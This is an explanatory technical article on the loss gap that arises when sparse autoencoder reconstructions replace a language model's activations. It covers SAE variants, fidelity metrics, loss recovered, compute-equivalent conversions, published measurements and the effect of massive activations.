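# The loss gap when sparse autoencoder reconstructions replace a language model's activations

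## Sparse autoencoders and the splice test

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal states to break them into parts a person can interpret. It takes the vector of numbers at one point in the model's computation and returns an approximation built from a few learned directions. To test whether the part left out matters, researchers replace the original vector with the approximation in the running model and measure how much worse the model then predicts text. This increase in prediction error is the loss gap. It is often larger than the accuracy of the approximation would suggest, and researchers disagree about why and about how much it should count against an SAE.

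### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, at each token, a probability for every token that could come next. The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and then passes it through a stack of layers. The embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far is called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map, computes a new vector, and adds it to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the channel through which all the layers communicate. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

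An activation here is the vector $x \in \mathbb{R}^d$ that the model holds at one layer for one token. Most work on the loss gap concerns residual stream activations, but the outputs of each layer's attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron) are also reasonable targets. Attention moves information between tokens, while the MLP processes each token's vector separately. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs at all three sites in every layer of two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

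Interpreting an activation one coordinate, or neuron, at a time mostly fails because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, rather than its own neuron. These directions interfere with one another, but the interference stays tolerable if each feature is rare, because few are then present at once.

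If that account is right, an activation should be roughly a sum

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i ,$$

with a fixed offset $b$, far more directions $d_i$ than dimensions, and almost all the coefficients $f_i(x)$ equal to zero. The last condition does most of the work. With more directions than dimensions, endlessly many combinations can add up to the same vector, and only the demand for a sparse one narrows the choice.

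The directions an SAE finds can be very specific. One that Bricken and colleagues found responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that direction is active. The neuron whose activity correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. At about the same time, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that SAE directions scored as more interpretable than those from other methods. Neither result settles whether a model is fundamentally composed of such directions or whether they are just a convenient description after the fact, and Bricken and colleagues took no position on the question.

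### The autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation into a long list of mostly zero coefficients, and a decoder, which turns the list back into a vector:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are matrices, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. (Some versions subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ from $x$ before encoding, which is equivalent to changing $b_{\text{enc}}$.) Each entry of $f(x)$, together with the column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ it multiplies, is a latent, which many papers call a feature. Researchers can choose the number of latents $M$. Bricken and colleagues used between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating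 sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

Training runs over a very large collection of activations, often billions, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. The loss for one activation is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)) .$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$. The second penalises codes that are not sparse, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. For a given method and dictionary size, a sparser code almost always means a worse reconstruction.

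The main variants differ in $\sigma$ and $S$:

- A ReLU SAE keeps every positive pre-activation (an entry of $W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}$), zeroes the rest, and penalises the sum of the coefficients, the L1 norm.
- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and zeroes the rest, so it needs no sparsity penalty.
- A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own learned threshold, zeroes whatever falls below it, leaves the rest unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents.

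Suppose four latents have pre-activations 2.0, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.4. ReLU keeps the first three. TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only 2.0, and JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5 keeps 2.0 and 0.6.

The later variants exist largely because the L1 penalty makes reconstructions too short, even when the SAE has found the right direction. Suppose an activation is exactly $a$ times one unit-length direction, with $a$ comfortably larger than $\lambda$. If a ReLU SAE gives that direction the coefficient $f$, its loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues call this shrinkage in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They removed it by choosing which latents are active separately from estimating their size. Simply rescaling an ordinary SAE's coefficients recovered only a small part of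 the improvement, so the L1 penalty apparently leads to worse directions too.

TopK and JumpReLU avoid the problem by controlling the number of active features directly. Small changes to a threshold don't change this number, so training has no gradient to follow. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) got around this by using an approximate gradient near each threshold. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, their JumpReLU SAEs matched or slightly beat TopK at equal sparsity. For their 2026 release, He and colleagues still chose JumpReLU.

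### Measuring the reconstruction

Two numbers describe how closely $\hat{x}$ matches $x$. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$ over many tokens. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, which varies between models and between layers, so most papers divide it by the total variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, write the resulting fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) as

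$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A perfect SAE has an FVU of 0. One that ignores its input and always returns the mean has an FVU of 1. Variance explained is one minus the FVU, so an SAE with an FVU of 0.1 explains 90% of the variance.

L0 measures sparsity as the average number of latents active per token, which in a TopK SAE is $k$. A fidelity figure means little without L0, since reconstruction becomes trivial once the number of active latents approaches the dimension of the activation. Gao and colleagues point out that the opposite extreme is also degenerate, because an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible vector, yet explain nothing. An SAE can therefore score well on both fidelity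 and sparsity and still be useless, though in practice SAEs operate far from either limit.

### The splice, step by step

All of these quantities concern the activation alone. The splice test brings in the rest of the model.

1. Run the intact language model on text that played no part in training the SAE, and record its next-token probabilities at every position.
2. Run the model again on the same text, but stop at layer $l$, where it holds an activation $x_t$ for each token $t$.
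3. Encode and decode each $x_t$ with the SAE to get $\hat{x}_t$.
4. Put $\hat{x}_t$ in the place of $x_t$ at every token.
5. Run the remaining layers, with their weights frozen, on the substituted vectors.
6. Compare the new next-token probabilities with the recorded ones.

Splicing the residual stream at layer $l$ replaces all the information that later layers receive about the text. Because attention draws on earlier positions, an error at one token can damage predictions many tokens later. A splice at an MLP or attention output is milder because it replaces only one term in the sum that forms the residual stream.

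In their paper on Gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues define $\text{CE}(\varphi)$ as the model's average loss when a function $\varphi$ replaces each activation $x$ with $\varphi(x)$. This is the intact model's loss when $\varphi$ is the identity function, and the spliced model's loss when $\varphi$ is the SAE. If $\varphi$ returns zero for every input, the model is badly broken, and its loss is the zero point for a rescaled score called loss recovered.

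Papers differ in how much text they evaluate on and which tokens they exclude. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 1,000 held-out sequences of 128 tokens and averaged over all non-padding positions. The JumpReLU evaluation used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and excluded padding and the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text.

### Comparing the outputs

Cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Even the intact model has a loss well above zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly, so the informative quantity is the difference

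$$\text{loss gap} = \text{CE}(\text{SAE}) - \text{CE}(\text{identity}).$$

Delisle and Tan call it splice cost, and the JumpReLU paper calls it delta LM loss.

Cross-entropy looks only at the token that came next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution. If $P$ holds the original model's probabilities at some position and $Q$ the spliced model's, then

$$\text{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

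which is zero when the two agree on every token and positive otherwise.

Take a vocabulary of just three tokens, and suppose that A is the one that actually comes next.

| Token | Original probability | Spliced probability |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The original loss at this position is $-\ln 0.7 = 0.357$ nats and the spliced loss is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$, so the loss gap is 0.336. The KL divergence is

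$$0.7 \ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1 \ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.2} = 0.2355 - 0.0811 - 0.0693 \approx 0.085 .$$

The two figures differ by a factor of four although they describe the same change. If the next token had been B, the splice would have lowered the loss by 0.405 nats, and if it had been C, by 0.693 nats. The average change in loss over the three outcomes, weighted by the original model's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, is an increase of 0.085 nats, which equals the KL divergence. The KL divergence is therefore the loss gap that would result if text followed the original model's predictions. Real text doesn't follow them exactly, so the measured loss gap can in principle be negative, when a splice happens to correct one of the model's mistakes, while the KL divergence is positive whenever the spliced model's predictions differ from the original's.

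*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) points out that researchers usually train SAEs to minimise squared error on stored, shuffled activations, but then judge them by the model's cross-entropy after a splice. End-to-end training is the exception, because it includes the model's output in the objective. Keeping the later layers out of training has an advantage that Bricken and colleagues relied on. If a latent has a sensible effect on the model's output, that effect is independent evidence that the model uses that direction. The drawback is that squared error gives the same penalty to an error that barely affects the later layers' output and an equally long one that ruins the prediction.

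Reconstruction error and the damage to the model's predictions are only loosely related in practice. Gao and colleagues found that, among SAEs of one type at a fixed L0, the loss gap and the KL divergence follow a clean power law in the squared error as the SAE grows. But the relation differs between types of SAE. At the same squared error, their TopK SAEs damaged GPT-2 small's predictions less than SAEs with other activation functions did. He and colleagues found that allowing more active latents barely changed the variance explained, averaged over the layers of Qwen3-1.7B, but generally brought the spliced model's performance closer to the original's.

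## How the loss gap is measured and how large it is

The loss gap is measured in nats, which are easier to interpret when converted to perplexity. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss, so a model with a perplexity of 20 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 20 candidates. A loss gap of $g$ nats multiplies perplexity by $e^g$, whatever the loss was before the splice. A gap of 0.1 nats therefore raises perplexity by 11%, a gap of 0.25 by 28%, and a gap of 1 nat by 172%. A gap of 0.25 nats also means that the spliced model assigns the correct token about 78% of the probability it had before, as a geometric average over tokens.

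Whether the loss gap counts as large depends on the comparison. Many papers compare the model running on reconstructions with the same model after its activations have been ablated, which makes nearly any reconstructions look good. The same reconstructions look much worse when the comparison is with a weaker model trained with less compute.

### Loss recovered

The first comparison gives the score called loss recovered:

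$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\text{CE(zero)} - \text{CE(SAE)}}{\text{CE(zero)} - \text{CE(identity)}} .$$

CE(zero) is the model's loss under zero ablation, which replaces every activation at the chosen layer with a vector of zeros. The score is 100% if splicing in the reconstructions leaves the loss unchanged and 0% if it raises the loss as much as zero ablation does.

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2 nats, the spliced model 3, and the zero-ablated model 13. Loss recovered is $(13 - 3)/(13 - 2) = 10/11$, or 91%, but the loss has still risen by 1 nat, which raises perplexity from about 7 to 20. Each percentage point corresponds to 0.11 nats, so a score of 95% would still leave a gap of 0.55 nats.

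The score is high because its denominator, the increase in loss from zeroing the residual stream, is very large. Zeroing removes all information about the preceding text from the later layers' input, and it also makes that input unlike any in training. Gao and colleagues object that a very poor account of the model's behaviour can score well against such a baseline.

Published measurements show how extreme the zero-ablation baseline can be. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) proposes an SAE with a trainable activation function and evaluates more than a hundred existing SAEs for comparison, including 24,576-latent ReLU SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 small's residual stream. The paper reports both the loss gap and loss recovered, so dividing the gap by the unrecovered fraction gives approximately how much zero ablation increases the loss at each layer.

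| GPT-2 small layer | L0 | Loss gap (nats) | Loss recovered | Implied cost of zero ablation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 0.066 | 98.6% | 5 |
| 3 | 26 | 0.162 | 98.4% | 10 |
| 4 | 34 | 0.124 | 99.1% | 14 |
| 9 | 72 | 0.162 | 98.8% | 14 |
| 11 | 60 | 0.243 | 96.3% | 7 |

The gap at layer 4 is nearly twice the gap at layer 2, but the layer 4 SAE has the higher loss recovered score. Layers 3 and 9 have the same gap but different scores. The score therefore can't be used to rank SAEs from different layers by their gap, even within one small model.

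The 14-nat increase in loss from zero-ablation at layer 4 is also larger than the increase from uniform guessing. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave each token the same probability would have a loss of $\ln 50{,}257 = 10.8$ nats. The zero-ablated model does worse because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens. If the intact model's loss is around 3.5 nats, a splice at layer 4 that reduced the model to uniform guessing would still recover nearly half of the loss.

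Some researchers use mean ablation instead, replacing each activation with the average activation over a dataset. The average contains no information about the particular text, so the comparison is still with a model that can't use its input. But it keeps the constant offset that later layers normally receive, so the loss usually rises less and the score is stricter. If mean ablation in the example above gave a loss of 8 nats rather than 13, loss recovered would fall from 91% to $(8 - 3)/(8 - 2) = 83\%$, even though the loss with the SAE spliced in would still be 3 nats. Mean ablation also gives the score the same reference point as the FVU, an SAE that always returns the mean.

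The denominator, which is the increase in loss from ablation, also depends on the site. Ablating one MLP output leaves the rest of the residual stream in place and typically raises the loss far less than ablating the stream itself. If ablating the MLP output raises the loss by 0.5 nats, a gap of 0.1 nats means 80% of the loss is recovered. The same gap means 99% is recovered on a residual stream whose ablation raises the loss by 10 nats.

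Zero-ablation scores are still common. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* uses one as its main measure of the effect on the model. The paper's most compressed SAE for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, which allows each latent's direction only seven non-zero entries, achieves 84% of the loss recovered by an ordinary SAE. This ratio of two ratios can hide a large difference in loss gap. If the ordinary SAE recovered 95% of the loss, the compressed one would recover about 80%, and its loss gap would be four times as large.

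### Converting the gap into training compute

Gao and colleagues prefer to ask how much pretraining compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the spliced one. The conversion rests on a scaling law, an empirical formula for how loss falls as developers spend more computation on training. A common form is

$$L(C) = E + a\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the compute, $a$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants, and $E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains at any scale. The reducible loss of the intact model is then $L - E = a\,C^{-\alpha}$. A splice with a loss gap of $g$ leaves the model with the loss of a hypothetical model trained on less compute $C'$, for which $L + g - E = a\,C'^{-\alpha}$. Dividing one equation by the other gives

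$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L - E}{L + g - E}\right)^{1/\alpha} .$$

Under this formula, a small gap can correspond to a large reduction in equivalent training compute. The formula compares the gap only with the reducible part of the loss, which is small in a good model, and the exponent $1/\alpha$ is large because loss falls slowly with compute. With $\alpha = 0.15$ and $E = 1.7$ nats, illustrative values close to published fits, a gap of 0.1 nats makes a model with a loss of 2.5 nats equivalent to one trained with 46% of the compute. For a model with a loss of 2.0 nats, the same gap reduces the equivalent compute to 15%. Both splices have the same raw loss gap, although the second undoes far more of what training achieved.

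For the splice that raised the loss from 2 to 3 nats, which recovered 91% of the loss on the zero-ablation scale, the formula gives a compute ratio of about 1 in 18,000. The exact number is unreliable, because lowering $E$ from 1.7 to 1.5 with the same $\alpha$ changes it to about 1 in 1,500. The closer a model's loss is to the irreducible loss, the more the ratio depends on the estimate of the irreducible loss, which nobody can observe directly.

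In the best-known use of this measure, from June 2024, Gao and colleagues spliced a TopK SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network. The spliced model's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, which the paper reports only in a footnote. OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, lists the roughly tenfold reduction in equivalent compute among the work's limitations.

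Gao and colleagues trained the SAE on 40 billion tokens in 64-token contexts but lacked the compute to train it to convergence, so a longer run would probably have narrowed the gap somewhat. They also found that, with the number of active latents held fixed, larger language models needed larger SAEs to reach the same squared error. An SAE of a given size should therefore reconstruct a larger model's activations less accurately.

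Few other researchers can repeat the calculation because it requires a scaling curve for the same model, measured on the same kind of text. OpenAI could fit this curve using a series of smaller models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. Developers of open models often release only a few sizes, trained on different amounts of data, which makes a fitted curve much less certain. This is one reason most papers still report the gap in nats or as loss recovered.

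### Performance on benchmarks

Even a reliable compute figure would describe only the average loss. A gap of 0.1 nats could come from an increase of 0.1 nats on every token or of 10 nats on one token in a hundred. A model trained on less compute and a spliced model can therefore have the same average loss but do badly on different tokens.

Anders and Bloom's *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) was an early attempt to find where models fail when SAE reconstructions replace their activations. They replaced GPT-2 small's residual stream activations one layer at a time and tested the model on web text and on LAMBADA, a benchmark that tests prediction of a passage's last word. On passages no longer than those used to train the SAEs, the model generally did well, though SAEs in later layers did more damage. On longer passages it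 performed poorly, and SAEs in early layers did the most damage.

An SAE that passes a test on short text may fail badly in ordinary use, where contexts run to thousands of tokens. Yin and colleagues evaluated on windows of 128 tokens, so their figures are best read as loss gaps for short contexts.

### The gaps of current SAEs

Yin and colleagues evaluated open SAEs from SAEBench as well as the GPT-2 SAEs. SAEBench is a benchmark suite that includes SAEs trained at matching widths and sparsities. The table below gives the loss gaps, averaged over about 410,000 tokens of web text, for the suite's TopK SAEs on the residual streams of EleutherAI's Pythia-160m and Google's Gemma 2 2B.

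| Model and layer | L0 | 4,096 latents | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, layer 8 | 20 | 0.521 | 0.353 | 0.276 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 8 | 80 | 0.222 | 0.154 | 0.114 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 8 | 320 | 0.038 | 0.036 | 0.034 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 20 | 0.547 | 0.344 | 0.250 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 80 | 0.219 | 0.125 | 0.094 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 320 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.031 |

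(The Gemma values are multiples of 1/64 of a nat because the evaluation ran at low numerical precision, so differences of about 0.016 nats between them mean little.)

Making the SAE 16 times wider roughly halves the gap at an L0 of 20 or 80, but allowing four times as many active latents shrinks it more. In both models, an SAE with 4,096 latents and an L0 of 80 has a smaller gap than one with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 20.

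Giving up sparsity makes it easy to get a small gap. With an L0 of 640, the Pythia SAEs have gaps of only about 0.01 nats, but Pythia-160m's activations have just 768 dimensions, so the code has nearly as many active entries as the vector it is supposed to simplify. Yin and colleagues' main results for Gemma 2 2B have this problem to a lesser degree. The existing SAEs in those results have gaps of 0.016 to 0.031 nats, with L0 between 640 and 1,272.

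In practice, people use much sparser SAEs. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the documentation for a set of SAEs trained on the 4-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3, generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000 latents and an L0 between 30 and 60. The closest match in the SAEBench measurements is the widest Pythia SAE at an L0 of 40, with a gap of 0.170 nats. For Gemma 2 2B, the recommended L0 range falls between the rows for 20 and 80, where the widest SAEs have gaps of 0.250 and 0.094 nats.

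Splicing a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction into a small model's residual stream at one middle layer raises the loss by an estimated 0.1 to 0.25 nats, which increases perplexity by about 10% to 30%. On Gemma 2 2B, that corresponds to a loss recovered score of roughly 97% to 99%. Splicing reconstructions into several layers at once raises the loss more.

The type of SAE can matter as much as its size. On Pythia-160m, a ReLU SAE with 4,096 latents and an L0 of 79 has a gap of 0.526 nats, more than twice that of the TopK SAE with the same width and nearly the same L0. This is consistent with the L1 penalty shrinking the ReLU SAE's activations. Older results from ReLU SAEs therefore overstate the gap that current training methods leave, but TopK SAEs, which don't need the penalty, still leave a substantial gap.

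The gap also grows with depth in the GPT-2 small SAEs from the first table. It rises from 0.021 nats at layer 0, with an L0 of 13, to 0.243 nats at layer 11, with an L0 of 60, even though the later SAEs have more active latents. The rise isn't perfectly steady, but Gao and colleagues found the same trend in their own SAEs for this model.

Larger open models now have SAEs at every layer. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 that December for all sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe SAEs with 16,000 and 256,000 latents throughout each model, and with up to a million latents at four selected depths. They report the raw loss gap and the FVU rather than loss recovered, on sequences of 1,024 tokens, eight times as long as those Yin and colleagues used. In Gemma 3 1B, wider SAEs and higher L0 reduced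 the loss gap and had little effect on how interpretable an automated system judged the latents to be.

McDougall and colleagues also compared SAEs for the residual stream with SAEs for MLP and attention outputs. All three kinds left roughly the same fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), but the loss gap was consistently higher for the residual stream, where a splice replaces more of what the later layers receive. Researchers therefore can't estimate the loss gap from FVU without knowing which activations the SAE reconstructs.

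## Why a small squared error can cause a large loss

Squared error depends only on an error's length, but the model's later layers respond far more strongly to errors in some directions than in others. Training on squared error also pushes an SAE to prioritise the directions in which activations vary most, and these aren't always the directions that most affect the model's predictions.

### The loss as a function of the error

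Hold the text fixed and treat the model's loss as a function $L(x)$ of the activation at one token. A splice replaces $x$ with $\hat{x} = x - e$, where $e$ is the reconstruction error. If $e$ is small, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L(x - e) - L(x) \approx -\,g^\top e + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top H e .$$

The gradient $g$ contains the slope of the loss along each coordinate of the activation. The Hessian matrix $H$ contains the curvature, which is how quickly those slopes change.

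The gradient term can raise or lower the loss, and it mostly cancels over many tokens. If text followed the model's predictions, the average loss gap would equal the KL divergence, which has its minimum of zero at $e = 0$. A smooth function has zero slope at its minimum, so the gradient term would average to exactly zero. Real text differs somewhat from even a well-trained model's predictions, but most of the average effect of a small error should still come from the curvature term.

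Because $H$ is symmetric, there is a set of perpendicular unit directions $u_i$, each with its own curvature $h_i$, for which

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top H e = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i\,(u_i^\top e)^2, \qquad \lVert e \rVert^2 = \sum_i (u_i^\top e)^2 .$$

The two sums differ only in the weights $h_i$. Squared error weights every direction equally, while the loss weights each one by its curvature. An error with a squared length of 1 raises the loss by 0.01 nats if it lies along a direction with a curvature of 0.02, and by 1 nat if the curvature is 2, even though the MSE is the same in both cases.

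For a given MSE, the loss gap can therefore be anywhere from the MSE times half the smallest curvature to the MSE times half the largest curvature. This may be why Gao and colleagues found a clean relation between squared error and loss within each type of SAE, but a different relation for each type. SAEs of the same type probably spread their errors over directions in similar proportions as they get larger, and a different activation function probably changes those proportions.

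The curvature has an explicit form when averaged over the model's own predictions. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, with respect to the activation. Let $p$ be the vector of next-token probabilities. Then

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top J^\top \Sigma J e, \qquad \Sigma = \operatorname{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top .$$

This is half the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its probability. An error that raises every logit equally has no effect, and one that changes only the logits of very improbable tokens has almost none. An error that raises the logit of one plausible token and lowers that of another can have a large effect. For the earlier three-token example, the formula gives 0.076 nats, close to the exact KL divergence of 0.085.

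Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, call training on squared error an "objective-metric mismatch" because $J^\top \Sigma J$ defines a different distance from the ordinary one. Two activations can be close in ordinary distance and lead to very different predictions, or far apart and lead to nearly the same ones. Small errors in some directions have no effect at all on the output. The argument is theoretical, since Zaher and colleagues didn't compute this matrix for any model.

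A splice also changes the activations at every token, so a full expansion needs terms that link the error at one token to the error at another. Suppose a later attention head averages over 100 tokens, each with an error of length 1. The average error has a squared length of 1 if the errors all point the same way, but only about 0.01 if they are unrelated. The MSE is the same in both cases because it counts each token's error separately.

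The expansion fails for large errors. Suppose a model with a two-token vocabulary gives the correct token a probability of 0.99. Lowering that token's logit by 1 raises the loss by 0.017 nats, close to the expansion's estimate of 0.015. Lowering it by 10 raises the loss by 5.4 nats, but the expansion estimates only 0.6. The loss is almost flat near a confident prediction, so the local curvature is a poor guide to the loss once an error is large enough to overturn the prediction. SAEs often leave a tenth or more of the variance unexplained, which may be well outside the range where the expansion is accurate. The expansion shows why an error's direction matters, but it can't reliably convert an SAE's squared error into nats.

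### Variance and importance

Sensitivity to direction would matter less if SAEs happened to make their errors in harmless directions. Training on squared error gives them no reason to. Suppose a TopK SAE has room for one more active latent and must choose between two perpendicular directions:

| Direction | Size in the activation | Curvature | Squared error if omitted | Loss if omitted (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
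| A | 3 | 0.02 | 9 | 0.09 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Minimising squared error means keeping A and omitting B, which raises the loss by 1 nat. Keeping B and omitting A would give nine times the squared error but raise the loss by less than a tenth as much. Over a whole dataset, minimising squared error favours directions of high variance, whether or not the later layers use them.

The same problem affects methods that judge a latent by the size of its activation. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) argues that this size alone is a poor estimate of the latent's influence on the output, and also uses the gradient of the output with respect to the latent. Similarly, during training, *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) multiplies each latent's activation by the absolute slope of the loss along that latent's direction, which approximates how much the loss would change if the latent were switched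 off. The encoder then favours latents with high estimates, although the training objective is still reconstruction error.

### When one direction holds most of the variance

Delisle and Tan studied an extreme case of variance concentrated in one direction. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream after a middle layer of each of ten models, from GPT-2 to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. The SAEs had four times as many latents as the stream had dimensions, with 64 active per token. In these layers, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which the activations vary most.

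The cause is massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first. Early MLP layers write these values into the residual stream, where they help create attention sinks. Each attention head distributes a fixed total of attention over the available tokens, and a sink is a token that absorbs attention that isn't needed elsewhere. When Delisle and Tan excluded the first token from the calculation, the share of variance explained by the first principal component (PC1) fell from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen2.5-7B.

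One dominant direction makes variance explained look much better than it is. Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance, and call everything perpendicular to PC1 the content. Because the two parts are perpendicular, their squared errors add up:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} .$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, and less than 0.3% of the total squared error lay along it. Dropping the first term gives

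$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1} .$$

Suppose PC1 holds 99% of the variance and the SAE leaves 30% of the content, the other 1%, unexplained. The total FVU is $0.01 \times 0.3 = 0.003$, so the SAE appears to explain 99.7% of the variance. This approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in the models that Delisle and Tan measured. Their SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the content variance unexplained, so the total FVU understated the content error by a factor of about 890.

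The table combines their reconstruction results with the loss gaps. The last two columns show the effect of PC1 bypass, a remedy that keeps PC1 out of the SAE's training.

| Model | Variance in PC1 | Total FVU | Content FVU | Loss gap (nats) | Loss gap with PC1 bypass | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8.3% |
| Pythia-70m | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.6% |
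| Pythia-160m | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 0.159 | 0.147 | 7.8% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 0.108 | 0.097 | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 | 0.213 | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 | 0.065 | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 0.089 | 0.084 | 4.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 | 0.078 | 2.8% |

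Total FVU is almost useless for comparing these models. Gemma 2 9B has the highest total FVU, about 180 times that of Qwen2.5-7B, but the smallest loss gap. Content FVU avoids the inflated score but doesn't track the loss gap across models either. Pythia-70m has the lowest content FVU and the second-largest loss gap. Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-6.9b have similar content FVUs, but Pythia-6.9b's loss gap is more than twice as large. Content FVU is still a squared error, so it doesn't account for how sensitive each model is to errors in different directions.

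PC1 distorts the score, but the models do depend on it. Delisle and Tan replaced each activation's PC1 coefficient with the average coefficient, and the loss rose by 0.8 nats in GPT-2, 2.0 in Llama 3.1 8B and 5.9 in Qwen2.5-7B. When they instead used the average for the same token position, the loss rose by only 0.004 nats in GPT-2 and didn't measurably rise in Llama, but it still rose by 1.9 nats in Qwen2.5-7B. So in GPT-2 and Llama, a direction with about 97% of the variance carries almost nothing that the later layers use beyond the token's position.

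### Keeping the dominant direction out of training

In PC1 bypass, Delisle and Tan subtracted the PC1 part of each activation, trained the SAE on the remainder, and added the exact PC1 part back to the reconstruction before splicing the result into the language model. The SAE could then use all its latents for the content, and the model still received the values it needs for attention sinks.

This reduced the loss gap in Qwen2.5-7B by 43.8%, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats, but by only 0.6% to 10.6% in the other eight models in the table. Massive activations therefore explain a large part of the gap only in Qwen2.5-7B.

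The difference probably comes from how many latents an ordinary SAE uses to rebuild PC1. At tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least partly aligned with PC1 in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4b and Qwen2.5-7B, but these tokens make up only 1% to 3% of the total. At ordinary tokens, the SAE used about three such latents in GPT-2, about one in Pythia-1.4b and 27 in Qwen2.5-7B. Bypass therefore freed up a large part of the code at nearly every token in Qwen2.5-7B, and content FVU fell by a third there, compared with less than 5% in the other models.

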